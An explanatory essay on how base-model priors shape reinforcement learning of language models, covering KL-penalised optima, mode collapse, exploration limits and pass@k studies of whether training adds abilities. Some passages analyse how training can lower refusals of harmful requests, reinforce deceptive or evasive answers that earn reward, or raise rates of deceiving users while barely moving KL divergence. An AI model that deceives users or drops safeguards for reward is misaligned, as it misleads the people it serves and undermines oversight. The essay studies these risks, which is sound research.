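Researchers can't easily remove an adult's prior knowledge, but they can make it useless. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They redrew the game to remove familiar cues but kept the layout, the reward and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each main version without being told the goal.

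| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace objects, hiding what they are | 4.3 |
| Textured background hides where one can walk or climb | 4.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
| Textured background, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
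| Plain blocks, hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
| All these visual cues about objects removed | about 20 |

The general assumptions mattered most. Players lost more time when they couldn't pick out objects or rely on similar things to behave alike than when they couldn't recognise a key. The last figure probably understates the difficulty, since many people gave up before finishing and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

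The redrawn games might just have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent on smaller versions of the game, because the full one was too hard for the agents of 2018. Hiding the objects' identities, the objects themselves or the walkable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed almost twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image and so treats similar patches similarly. The agent therefore had a prior, built in by its designers, before it learned anything. Some of the networks that Pandey and colleagues compared with chicks were also convolutional.

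A prior can also hurt performance. In another game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess. The players went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. An agent making random moves collected almost four times as much reward.

A reasoner built on a language model resembles the human players more than it does the 2018 agent, because its base has already learned from text that keys open doors. Researchers can also disguise tasks for models. *Survive or Collapse* did this for self-play by using an artificial language that no base model could have seen in pretraining.

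McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to put a chosen prior into a network. They started with a Bayesian model that prefers some artificial languages to others. They drew many languages from it and trained a network on one after another, each time adjusting the starting weights so that the network would learn the next language from fewer examples. Like the Bayesian model, the finished network could learn new formal patterns from a few examples. It could also learn from ordinary English text, and did better than a standard network on recursion (phrases inside phrases) and priming (the tendency to reuse a recent sentence structure).

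*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, published in August 2026, has reopened the question of what the training put into the network. It draws on work arguing that such training installs useful neural mechanisms rather than a Bayesian prior. For instance, a network that had learned to count might learn many artificial languages quickly without a general preference for simple ones. Faster learning shows that the starting weights help, but further tests are needed to identify which bias they contain.

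Pretraining may leave a model with a prior that favors probable text. Researchers can look for it by comparing performance on tasks that follow similar rules but differ in how common they are, such as making an acronym from the first letter of each word or from the second. McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 this way in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* o1 did far better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the task or the answer was probable, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

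The result is for o1, a 2024 model that much stronger ones have replaced. Its cause also remained uncertain, because OpenAI had not released o1's base model and McCoy and colleagues thought it likely that o1's own training had mixed next-word prediction with reinforcement learning. With Olmo 3's public checkpoints, anyone can now run the same test on a base model and on the reasoner trained from it.

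### Three designs

Researchers in these fields rely on three experimental designs. They deprive the learner of some experience, swap its starting point, or keep the starting point fixed and vary the experience that follows.

Animal researchers have long used deprivation to separate what an animal starts with from what it learns. In the mid-twentieth century, Eleanor Gibson and her colleagues raised rats in darkness and then placed them on a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other, both under glass. The rats avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats raised in darkness walked on both sides at first, but as their sight improved over a few days, they began avoiding the deep side too, even though the glass had always held them. An ability may therefore be missing after deprivation because something else, such as eyesight, is not yet working,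 rather than because the ability has to be learned.

For a language model, deprivation means leaving a kind of text out of pretraining. Doing this properly requires training a new base model, so researchers often look for an older one that lacks the text, as DeepSeek did when it chose a base released before o1. Such tests never remove everything. Critics of Spelke have argued that any stimulation might be crucial until someone has ruled it out. She answers that no experiment could meet that standard, since even a heartbeat is stimulation and an animal can't live without one, and that researchers should test the reasonable alternatives. Likewise, nobody can remove every trace of human self-correction from a web corpus, but removing worked solutions would test a specific explanation.

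Pandey and colleagues changed the starting point by giving the chicks' visual experience to untrained networks. Zhao and colleagues changed it by running Absolute Zero on Llama and several Qwen models, and other researchers have built reward models on different bases. But two starting points usually differ in many ways at once. Llama and Qwen had different architectures and training data, so a gap between their results doesn't show which difference mattered. McCoy and Griffiths had a cleaner comparison because they could change a network's starting weights without changing its architecture.

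Varying experience is easier with models than with animals because two training runs can begin from exactly the same weights, whereas the chicks in the two virtual worlds came from different eggs. The comparison of Absolute Zero with AceCoder used the same starting weights for both, so it measures what the two training loops did to that base, but it can't show what they would do to another.

### Why one base and one loop are not enough

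A researcher can test whether a loop has the same effect on different base models by training each one with and without the loop. For example, the bases might be two models, A and B, and the test might measure how often each refuses harmful requests. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Refusals before the loop | Refusals after the loop | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
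| Base A | 96% | 72% | −24 |
| Base B, if the effects add | 80% | 56% | −24 |
| Base B, if the effects interact | 80% | 78% | −2 |

If B falls to 56%, the loop lowers each model's percentage by 24 points, and B is 16 points below A both before and after training. The two effects then add up to the 40-point gap between untrained A at 96% and trained B at 56%, with 16 points from the change of base and 24 from the loop.

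If B falls only to 78%, the difference can't be divided that way, because the share assigned to the base or the loop depends on which comes first. Untrained A and trained B are now 18 points apart. Changing the base first lowers refusals by 16 points, and the loop then lowers them by another 2. Running the loop first lowers them by 24 points, and changing the base then raises them by 6. Averaging the two orders would assign 5 points of the fall to the base and 13 to the loop, but these numbers would not describe what happened to either model.

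In the interacting case, training also reverses the ranking. A refuses more often than B before training and less often afterwards, so a developer who chose A for its high starting score would end up with the worse model. Absolute Zero training similarly reversed the ranking of the Coder and plain Qwen models in mathematics.

Whether effects are additive also depends on the scale used to measure them. In the additive case, the loop raises the rate at which A goes along with harmful requests from 4% to 28%, and B's from 20% to 44%. Both rates rise by 24 percentage points, but A's becomes seven times as high and B's only a little over twice as high. Someone estimating how many extra harmful answers the loop causes needs percentage points, while someone asking how badly it weakened a safeguard may care more about the ratio.

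The video game experiment has the same feature. Hiding the objects and their identities added 5.9 minutes to the average time, and removing the cues to surfaces and similarity added 5.8. If the two effects simply added up, removing both sets of cues would have brought the average to 13.5 minutes, but it came to about 20. Multiplying the two slowdowns would have given more than 32. Removing either set added more minutes when the other was already missing, presumably because players could otherwise fall back on the cues that remained.

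Chance could also produce an apparent interaction. In the invented example, the loop's effects on A and B differ by 22 points. If each refusal rate came from 500 separate prompts, the standard error of that difference would be about 3.4 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. With 50 prompts, the standard error would be almost 11 points. Two training runs with the same base and the same loop can also end differently, so a good crossed experiment repeats each run, which soon becomes expensive with large models.

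### An infant's inheritance and a base model's

Natural selection shaped an infant's prior in ancestors we share with many other animals. A base model learned its prior from human culture, mostly by predicting what people had written. Spelke describes children acquiring their language and much of the customs, beliefs and values around them during their first six years. A base model has already trained on a great deal of text about all of these before its learning loop begins, so what a child has to learn is already part of a self-taught reasoner's starting point.

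Findings about infants' innate values therefore don't carry over to base models. Even if infants turn out to have no inborn preference for helpers, a base model could still favour helping, because people have written so much in praise of it. Its training text also contains cruelty and deceit, along with written accounts of how to get away with both, which infants don't inherit through natural selection.

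There is also little reason to expect the two kinds of prior to be equally durable. Spelke argues that core knowledge lasts for life, and Wood and colleagues speculate that chicks retain it because parts of their brains stop changing after early critical periods. Standard reinforcement learning has no such protection for a base model's dispositions, which are stored in the same weights that training updates and can change at any point during it.

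## What does the mathematics of reinforcement learning preserve from the starting model?

Standard reinforcement learning can change any of a base model's dispositions, but many recipes include a KL penalty for moving far from the starting model. With this penalty, we can calculate the optimal probabilities exactly and compare them with the starting model's.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Training tries to maximise

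average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β is the penalty weight.

At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so every answer must offer the same gain from a little more probability. For answer y that gain is

r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − β.

Setting it equal to the same constant for every answer and solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

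where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times an exponential of the reward.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same result by rewriting the objective as a constant, β log Z, minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and this formula. The objective is highest when that divergence is zero, so it has only one optimum. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, also use the formula in reverse to infer the reward that would turn one model into another.

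Dividing the formula for one answer, A, by the formula for another, B, removes Z:

p(A)/p(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 whatever the penalty weight, and the ratio of their probabilities stays where pretraining left it. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make the rarer of two equally good answers more likely relative to the other, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

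Suppose a model can answer in three styles. A and B earn a reward of 1, C earns 0, and the penalty weight is 0.5.

| Style | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × exp(reward/0.5) | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 4.43 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

C almost disappears, while A remains three times as common as B. Always answering in style A would earn the full reward but score only 0.74 after the penalty, below the 0.80 the model scores with no training. The optimum scores 0.91.

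The penalties used in practice are often much weaker. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a penalty weight of 0.001 multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e^1000, or about 2 × 10^434. C's probability would then fall to almost zero, leaving A at 0.75 and B at 0.25. The paper cautions that the formula describes where training is heading, not how fast it gets there.

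A style covers many different answers, some right and some wrong. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, prove that if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor. With a very weak penalty, the trained model answers as if someone had sampled the starting model and thrown away the mistakes, so a style's new share is its share of the starting model's right answers. If the starting model uses style A 60% of the time and gets half of those answers right, and uses style B 20% of the time and gets 80% right, the ratio of A to B falls from 3:1 to a little under 2:1.

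The same is true of conduct that the reward ignores, such as whether the model is honest about what it guessed and what it checked. Among correct answers, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of honest to dishonest ones.

### Without the penalty, the commoner style gains

Some recipes, such as Absolute Zero's, leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Even without it, the starting probabilities affect how far each update moves the model.

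A language model calculates a raw score, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. For a model choosing directly among styles, the basic policy-gradient update changes the logit of style i by

learning rate × pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward).

The average reward in the example is 0.8, so A and B each earn 0.2 more than average. With a learning rate of 1, A's logit rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B's by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while C's falls by 0.16. A's increase is three times B's because A is sampled three times as often. The new probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.641, 0.197 and 0.162. B has become slightly less likely even though it always earns the full reward, and A is now 3.25 times as likely as B, up from 3 times.

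If training continues in small steps, A is about ten times as common as B by the time C has fallen to 1%. Training has strengthened the base model's leaning towards A, although the reward never favoured A over B.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove the general version in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. Under continuous updates of this kind, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their values of pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward), where pᵢ is an outcome's probability and rᵢ is its reward. They conclude that the model will inevitably collapse onto a few outcomes, even among equally rewarded ones. However, the more common style gains only while some answers still earn less than others, because if every available answer earns the same reward, none beats the average and the probabilities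 stop changing.

Sinha and colleagues also tested GRPO in a small grid world with four equally rewarding regions, and it put most of its probability on one of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* likewise reports that GRPO concentrates on a single solution once it has found one. Sinha and colleagues attribute this concentration to the aim of maximising average reward, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target that the reward and penalty define together.

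Both groups propose ways to weaken the starting model's influence. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how common the outcome is, which would bring A and B to 0.5 each in the example. GX-Chen and colleagues give rarer good answers a bonus. Under the penalty of 0.5, B would need a bonus of 0.5 × log 3, or about 0.55, to become as likely as A. But dividing by frequency works only for outcomes that the software counts separately. If it counts final answers, an honest solution and a dishonest one that end in the same number count as the same outcome, so the correction does not change the balance between them.

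### The exploration limit

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 1 answer out of 10,000. In a batch of 16 answers, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.9999^16 ≈ 0.0016,

or 0.16%. It would turn up in about one batch in 625, and training can't directly reinforce it before then, however well it would have scored.

If that behaviour is the only way to solve a problem, GRPO learns nothing from a batch without it, because all 16 answers get the same score and none is above the average. But GRPO strongly reinforces a single success. After it subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, the successful answer has a weight of almost +4 and each of the 15 failures has a weight of about −0.26.

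The penalised optimum has no such limit. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the formula would raise the probability of a problem's only right answer from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. Training can fail to reach that probability because it never samples the answer.

A habit that can appear on any problem has many more chances to appear during training than the solution to one particular problem. If a run generates five million answers, a habit that appears in 1 of every 10,000 would appear about 500 times. It is therefore risky to assume that behavior that is rare in a base model will stay rare, especially if it helps earn reward.

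Sampling has the same weakness when used to look for rare behaviour. An ordinary softmax gives every token some probability, so every finite answer that the generation rules allow is possible. Wu and colleagues therefore ask whether an answer is likely enough to appear within a fixed number of samples. They calculate that if 8,192 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700 at 95% confidence. A search of that size would miss a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 44% of the time.

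In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested the limit with two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Qu trained three small models on each operation alone. All three could perform both almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each.

Qu then gave each model 150 GRPO updates. The two Qwen models stayed at zero, while Gemma, a Google model, reached an average accuracy of 47.6% over three runs. The difference was that Gemma, according to its logs, had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. In a separate test, Qu first showed one of the Qwen models 100 examples of combined operations. This raised its accuracy from zero to 6.4%, and GRPO then raised it to 45.2%. These are toy tasks, but they show that a few lucky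 successes can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all.

### Coverage of the training data

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a formal measure of whether a base model makes good answers likely enough to find. For a reference distribution π and a model π̂, the coverage profile at N is

Cov_N = probability, when drawing y from π, that π(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N.

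The profile is the share of reference answers that the model is at least N times less likely to give than the reference is, so a lower figure is better. Suppose half the reference answers use a method that the model chooses 20% of the time, and the other half use one that it chooses once in 10,000 answers. The model is then 2.5 times less likely than the reference to use the first method and 5,000 times less likely to use the second, so the profile is 0.5 for N = 16 and zero for N = 10,000.

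Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N, a method that draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They have no such proof for GRPO and say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Best-of-N draws all its answers from a fixed model, whereas each GRPO update can make a useful answer more likely in the next batch. The theorem is therefore better evidence about what a base model already contains than about the limits of a long training run.

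They also show why pretraining tends to produce good coverage. Training on next-token prediction heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to text in its data, so the model learns not to make such text too unlikely. In their analysis, coverage improves faster than the usual measure of prediction error and doesn't get worse merely because answers are longer. The analysis assumes that the training data contains good answers to the task and that the family of models can represent the data.

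The argument applies to good and bad text alike. If pretraining gives the model a realistic chance of producing careful proofs, it should do the same for whatever evasions and deceptions people wrote down often enough. Reinforcement learning can then find either one, and the reward helps determine which becomes common.

### Why on-policy training stays close to its start

On-policy methods such as GRPO train a model on its own current answers, while supervised fine-tuning uses answers from elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that on-policy training keeps a model near its starting point even without a KL penalty. It proves that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards ends at whichever always-correct model has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. In the three-style example, that model uses style A 75% of the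 time and style B 25%.

This differs from Sinha's result, in which A keeps gaining on B, because the two proofs assume different updates. Shenfeld and colleagues treat each update as refitting the model almost completely to the correct answers in its current output, which would take the example straight to 0.75 and 0.25. An ordinary gradient step goes only part of the way and gives the more common style a bigger push. Their theorem also assumes a simpler family of models than neural networks, and they acknowledge that this difference may prevent exact convergence.

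Their experiments are stronger evidence for the general tendency. They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. Although GRPO had no KL penalty, the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as it improved at its new task. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lowered scores on the unrelated benchmarks much more.

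To find out why, the researchers compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that used the model's own answers stayed closer to the starting model, whether or not they also learned from mistakes. In a small image-classification experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose labels that kept the model as close as possible to its starting point. Reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions near the starting model, but a carefully designed set of examples can do the same, so reinforcement learning is not uniquely able to preserve old skills.

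Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights one or two orders of magnitude less than supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's output). But Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change poorly predicted how much a model forgot, so small updates are only weak evidence that its dispositions survived.

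Even a small KL divergence gives only limited reassurance that a model has kept its values. Suppose a model goes from deceiving its user in 1 answer out of 10,000 to 1 in 100, and its other answers keep their relative proportions. The divergence is only about 0.036, less than a third of the 0.124 in the worked example. KL divergence is an average, so a large change in a rare behaviour can add little to it. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting mostly with benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning or coding. The closest to a test of values is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common human falsehoods.

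### Shared weights and long training

The derivation treats each prompt separately, as though training could adjust the answers to one question without affecting the others. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on algebra can change how it responds to a request for medical advice. The forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues measured is an effect of this kind, and they say its mechanism remains unclear. The KL penalty usually covers only answers to the training prompts, and the formula doesn't determine how answers to other prompts change, so predicting how a trait spreads from one task to another requires a separate theory.

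Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed starting model and right-or-wrong rewards, the penalised optimum can't lower expected pass@k for any k. But Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that RLVR often lowers it, so real training must differ from this ideal in some way. Two likely reasons are growing concentration on common solutions and interference through shared weights.

Long training can also take a model far from where it began. ProRL, a training recipe from Nvidia, uses a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a more recent checkpoint. After each reset, the penalty measures distance from a model that training has already changed, so nothing limits the total distance from the starting model. In the three-style example, training to the optimum, resetting the reference and training to the new optimum would leave C with less than 0.5%. A and B would still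 be at 3 to 1, because resets don't affect ties.

Wu and colleagues tested a ProRL model on puzzles about colouring networks of 20 points. The starting model, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on worked reasoning, solved almost none on the first attempt and needed 4,096 attempts per puzzle to solve 90% of them. After training, the model solved 88% on its first attempt. Training had turned a skill that the starting model already had, but almost never showed in ordinary use, into its normal behaviour.

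New kinds of tasks can break ties in reward between A and B. Suppose A starts out three times as common as B, and a developer adds tasks on which B still earns 1 but A earns only 0.5. With a penalty weight of 0.5, A is only about 1.1 times as common as B at the optimum on those tasks. With a weight of 0.1, B is about 50 times as common as A.

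## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select among those the base model has?

Reinforcement learning can make a rare skill common, as it did with the colouring puzzles. It is harder to tell whether the training can add a skill that the base model lacked. A reasoner that solves more problems on its first attempt might only be more likely to give correct answers that its base could already produce. Researchers usually test this by giving the base model many more attempts.

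### Base models catch up with more attempts

The best-known test is Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions trained by zero-RL on mathematics. They measured pass@k, with k as high as 1,024, on six test sets ranging from school word problems to AIME. They ran similar comparisons in coding and visual reasoning, but the starting models there were already instruction-tuned.

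The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Even trained models that started almost 30% ahead eventually lost their lead.

This can happen because, for a problem that a model solves with probability p,

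pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only one and scores 50%. The trained model is far more useful, but it can't do anything the base model couldn't, and it has lost a skill.

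Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on real problems. Training raised accuracy on many of them from low to nearly 100%, and lowered it to zero on others. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could. In a later NeurIPS talk, they reported that a preliminary test on Magistral-medium, a much stronger reasoning model, gave the same result.

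They also measured how much probability the base model gave to the trained model's solutions. Per token, it was about as much as the base model gave to its own more typical answers. But this test covered only two AIME problems, and an average over tokens can hide large differences at a few decisive ones. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives ten of them a probability of 1% where the trained model gives 90%. If the two models give every other token the same probability, the base model's perplexity, the usual measure based on this average, is less than 5% higher, but it is about 3 × 10^19 times less likely to write that exact solution.

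Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from solutions written by R1, beat its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. A model of that size can learn to solve more problems when another model supplies the solutions, so the limit in the other experiments came from the training method rather than the size of the network.

A KL penalty did not help preserve the base model's range. Adding one with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is further evidence that real training departs from the penalised optimum.

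### How much do lucky guesses help?

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 attempts, so a model can score well when allowed many attempts without being able to solve the problem.

Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school word problems and, excluding one ambiguous case, for five of six AIME 2024 problems. These samples are small. The base models also overtook the trained ones on coding, and that result is harder to dismiss because a guessed program almost never passes a full set of tests.

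Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, modified pass@k to count an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with the DAPO recipe, and had an 8-billion-parameter language model check each solution several times.

On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version makes the stronger claim that RLVR can extend the boundary in both mathematics and coding.

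So lucky guesses probably inflate the base model's AIME scores at large k. But the detailed mathematics results come from one pair of models, and the checker was itself a reasoning model, which might be biased towards solutions written in a style like its own. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of the checker's hardest judgements by hand.

Rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning, because sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer. If 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and sound solutions are right 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time, the average reward is 0.26. GRPO then gives sound solutions an average weight of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. This is still selection, because it strengthens reasoning that the model has already sampled. It would also strengthen a bad habit that produced more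 right answers than the alternatives.

When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound. The increase may occur because the model uses the same weights for every problem, and a sound method helps on many problems while a lucky guess helps on only one. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

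### When training solves what the base could not

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets out a practical test of whether training has expanded the range of problems a model can solve. It has if the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solved in the same large number of attempts. This can't prove that the base model had no chance of solving them, only that its chance was too small to be useful.

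The usual example of reinforcement learning adding abilities is ProRL, Nvidia's recipe for long training runs. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite its success on letter puzzles that its starting model did poorly on in *RL Grokking Recipe*. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes lasting gains on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers suspect that earlier experiments covered too few subjects and stopped too early, though they also acknowledge some loss in pass@k. Such gains call for some caution, because ProRL's starting model could already solve most of the colouring puzzles, given enough attempts.

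A falling average can also hide new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems and tracked the test problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so overall pass@256 fell. Chance alone would produce some of these changes. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 500 has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved at least once in the next 256.

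Chen and colleagues' other experiment addresses this better. They sampled eight attempts at each problem and updated the model only on problems where all eight failed. GRPO would provide no training signal on these problems, but their method gives each failed attempt a reward of −1, which makes those mistakes less likely and other answers more likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on harder benchmarks, while training only on problems the model already solved tended to lower it.

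Chen and colleagues then built a full training method that concentrates on unsolved problems. On AIME 2025 it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three other benchmarks the difference from the base was at most 0.4 points. So training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but in these tests it didn't extend it far. Stopping early also helped. On two of the benchmarks, continuing ordinary training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 by only 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6.

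Sun and colleagues report the clearest case of a new ability. They adapted a 2010 computer game about sorting robots and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen in pretraining. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 0% at pass@128 on one family of these puzzles, and ordinary GRPO made no progress on them.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This had stopped helping after about 100 steps, and the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program. They switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

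Any chance of success the model had before training was too small to be useful, so in practice training added the skill. The added information came from the test cases, which rewarded partly correct programs. The model could already write such programs, so pretraining still provided the starting point. The training carried over to harder puzzles and new combinations of familiar skills in the researchers' other tests, but much less well to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

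In these studies, most of which used open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, ordinary RLVR on familiar kinds of mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions the base model could already produce. Giving partial credit, training for longer and focusing on unsolved problems can produce abilities that the base model didn't have in any usable form.

### Borrowing the trained model's choices

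Another way to find out what training added is to put parts of the trained model's behaviour into the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this one token at a time in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO.

The base model generates the text, except where the two models differ on the most likely next token. There, the software inserts the trained model's token. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain on 120 AIME problems.

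| How the answer is written | Correct on one attempt | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, with the base's own favourite token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's favourite token wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

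Starting the base model's answer with "Alright", the word that opens the trained model's answers, recovers over a third of the gain by itself. The base model could evidently already continue more carefully, but it seldom began in a way that led it to do so. Most of the remaining gain depends on which token the trained model picks, since choosing the base model's own most likely token at the same points helps much less (third row).

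The 4% figure understates the change. In 38 successful answers to problems the base model had failed 16 times, the software made 9,099 replacements that altered the text, or about 240 per answer. The trained model also ran at every step to determine where the replacements should go, so it gave a lot of guidance even though the base model generated most of the words.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gain by sharpening the base model's probabilities. Their sampler aims to raise the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescale, which makes common answers much more common. On a set of easier mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for reinforcement learning. On AIME, the sampler gave no consistent improvement. It also had trouble with longer answers and left more of them unfinished.

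This rules out the simple account in which training only makes the base model's most likely answers more likely, but it doesn't rule out selection in general. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40% and the right one 20%. Sharpening the distribution by raising each probability to the fourth power increases the odds against the right answer from 2:1 to 16:1. A reward shifts the odds toward the right answer, because it carries information about which answer is right.

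With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the base model 61.6%. The combined system's lead over the trained model is less likely to be due to chance than its lead over the base, and suggests that much of what training adds doesn't depend on the variety it takes away. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the trained model found reasoning unavailable to the base.

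Other pairs of models show similar patterns. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. Next-token probabilities hardly changed at more than 83% of positions in one version and 98% in the other. Inserting a small number of the base model's token choices into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base's level. Training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model, though the less restricted recipe also overturned some choices to which the base had given high probability. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions.

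### Steering the base model from inside

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to supply only the timing and type of each reasoning step, whereas replacing tokens supplies the trained model's actual words. They sorted sentences from a trained model's solutions into 5 to 15 types according to the model's internal activity. For each type, they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that, when added to the base model's internal activity, pushes it towards that kind of step.

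The base model then wrote the solutions. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activity determined which vector to apply. Steering about 5% to 12% of tokens closed an average of 76% of the gap between base and trained models, across four models trained by reinforcement learning. On school word problems, the largest base model rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the trained model.

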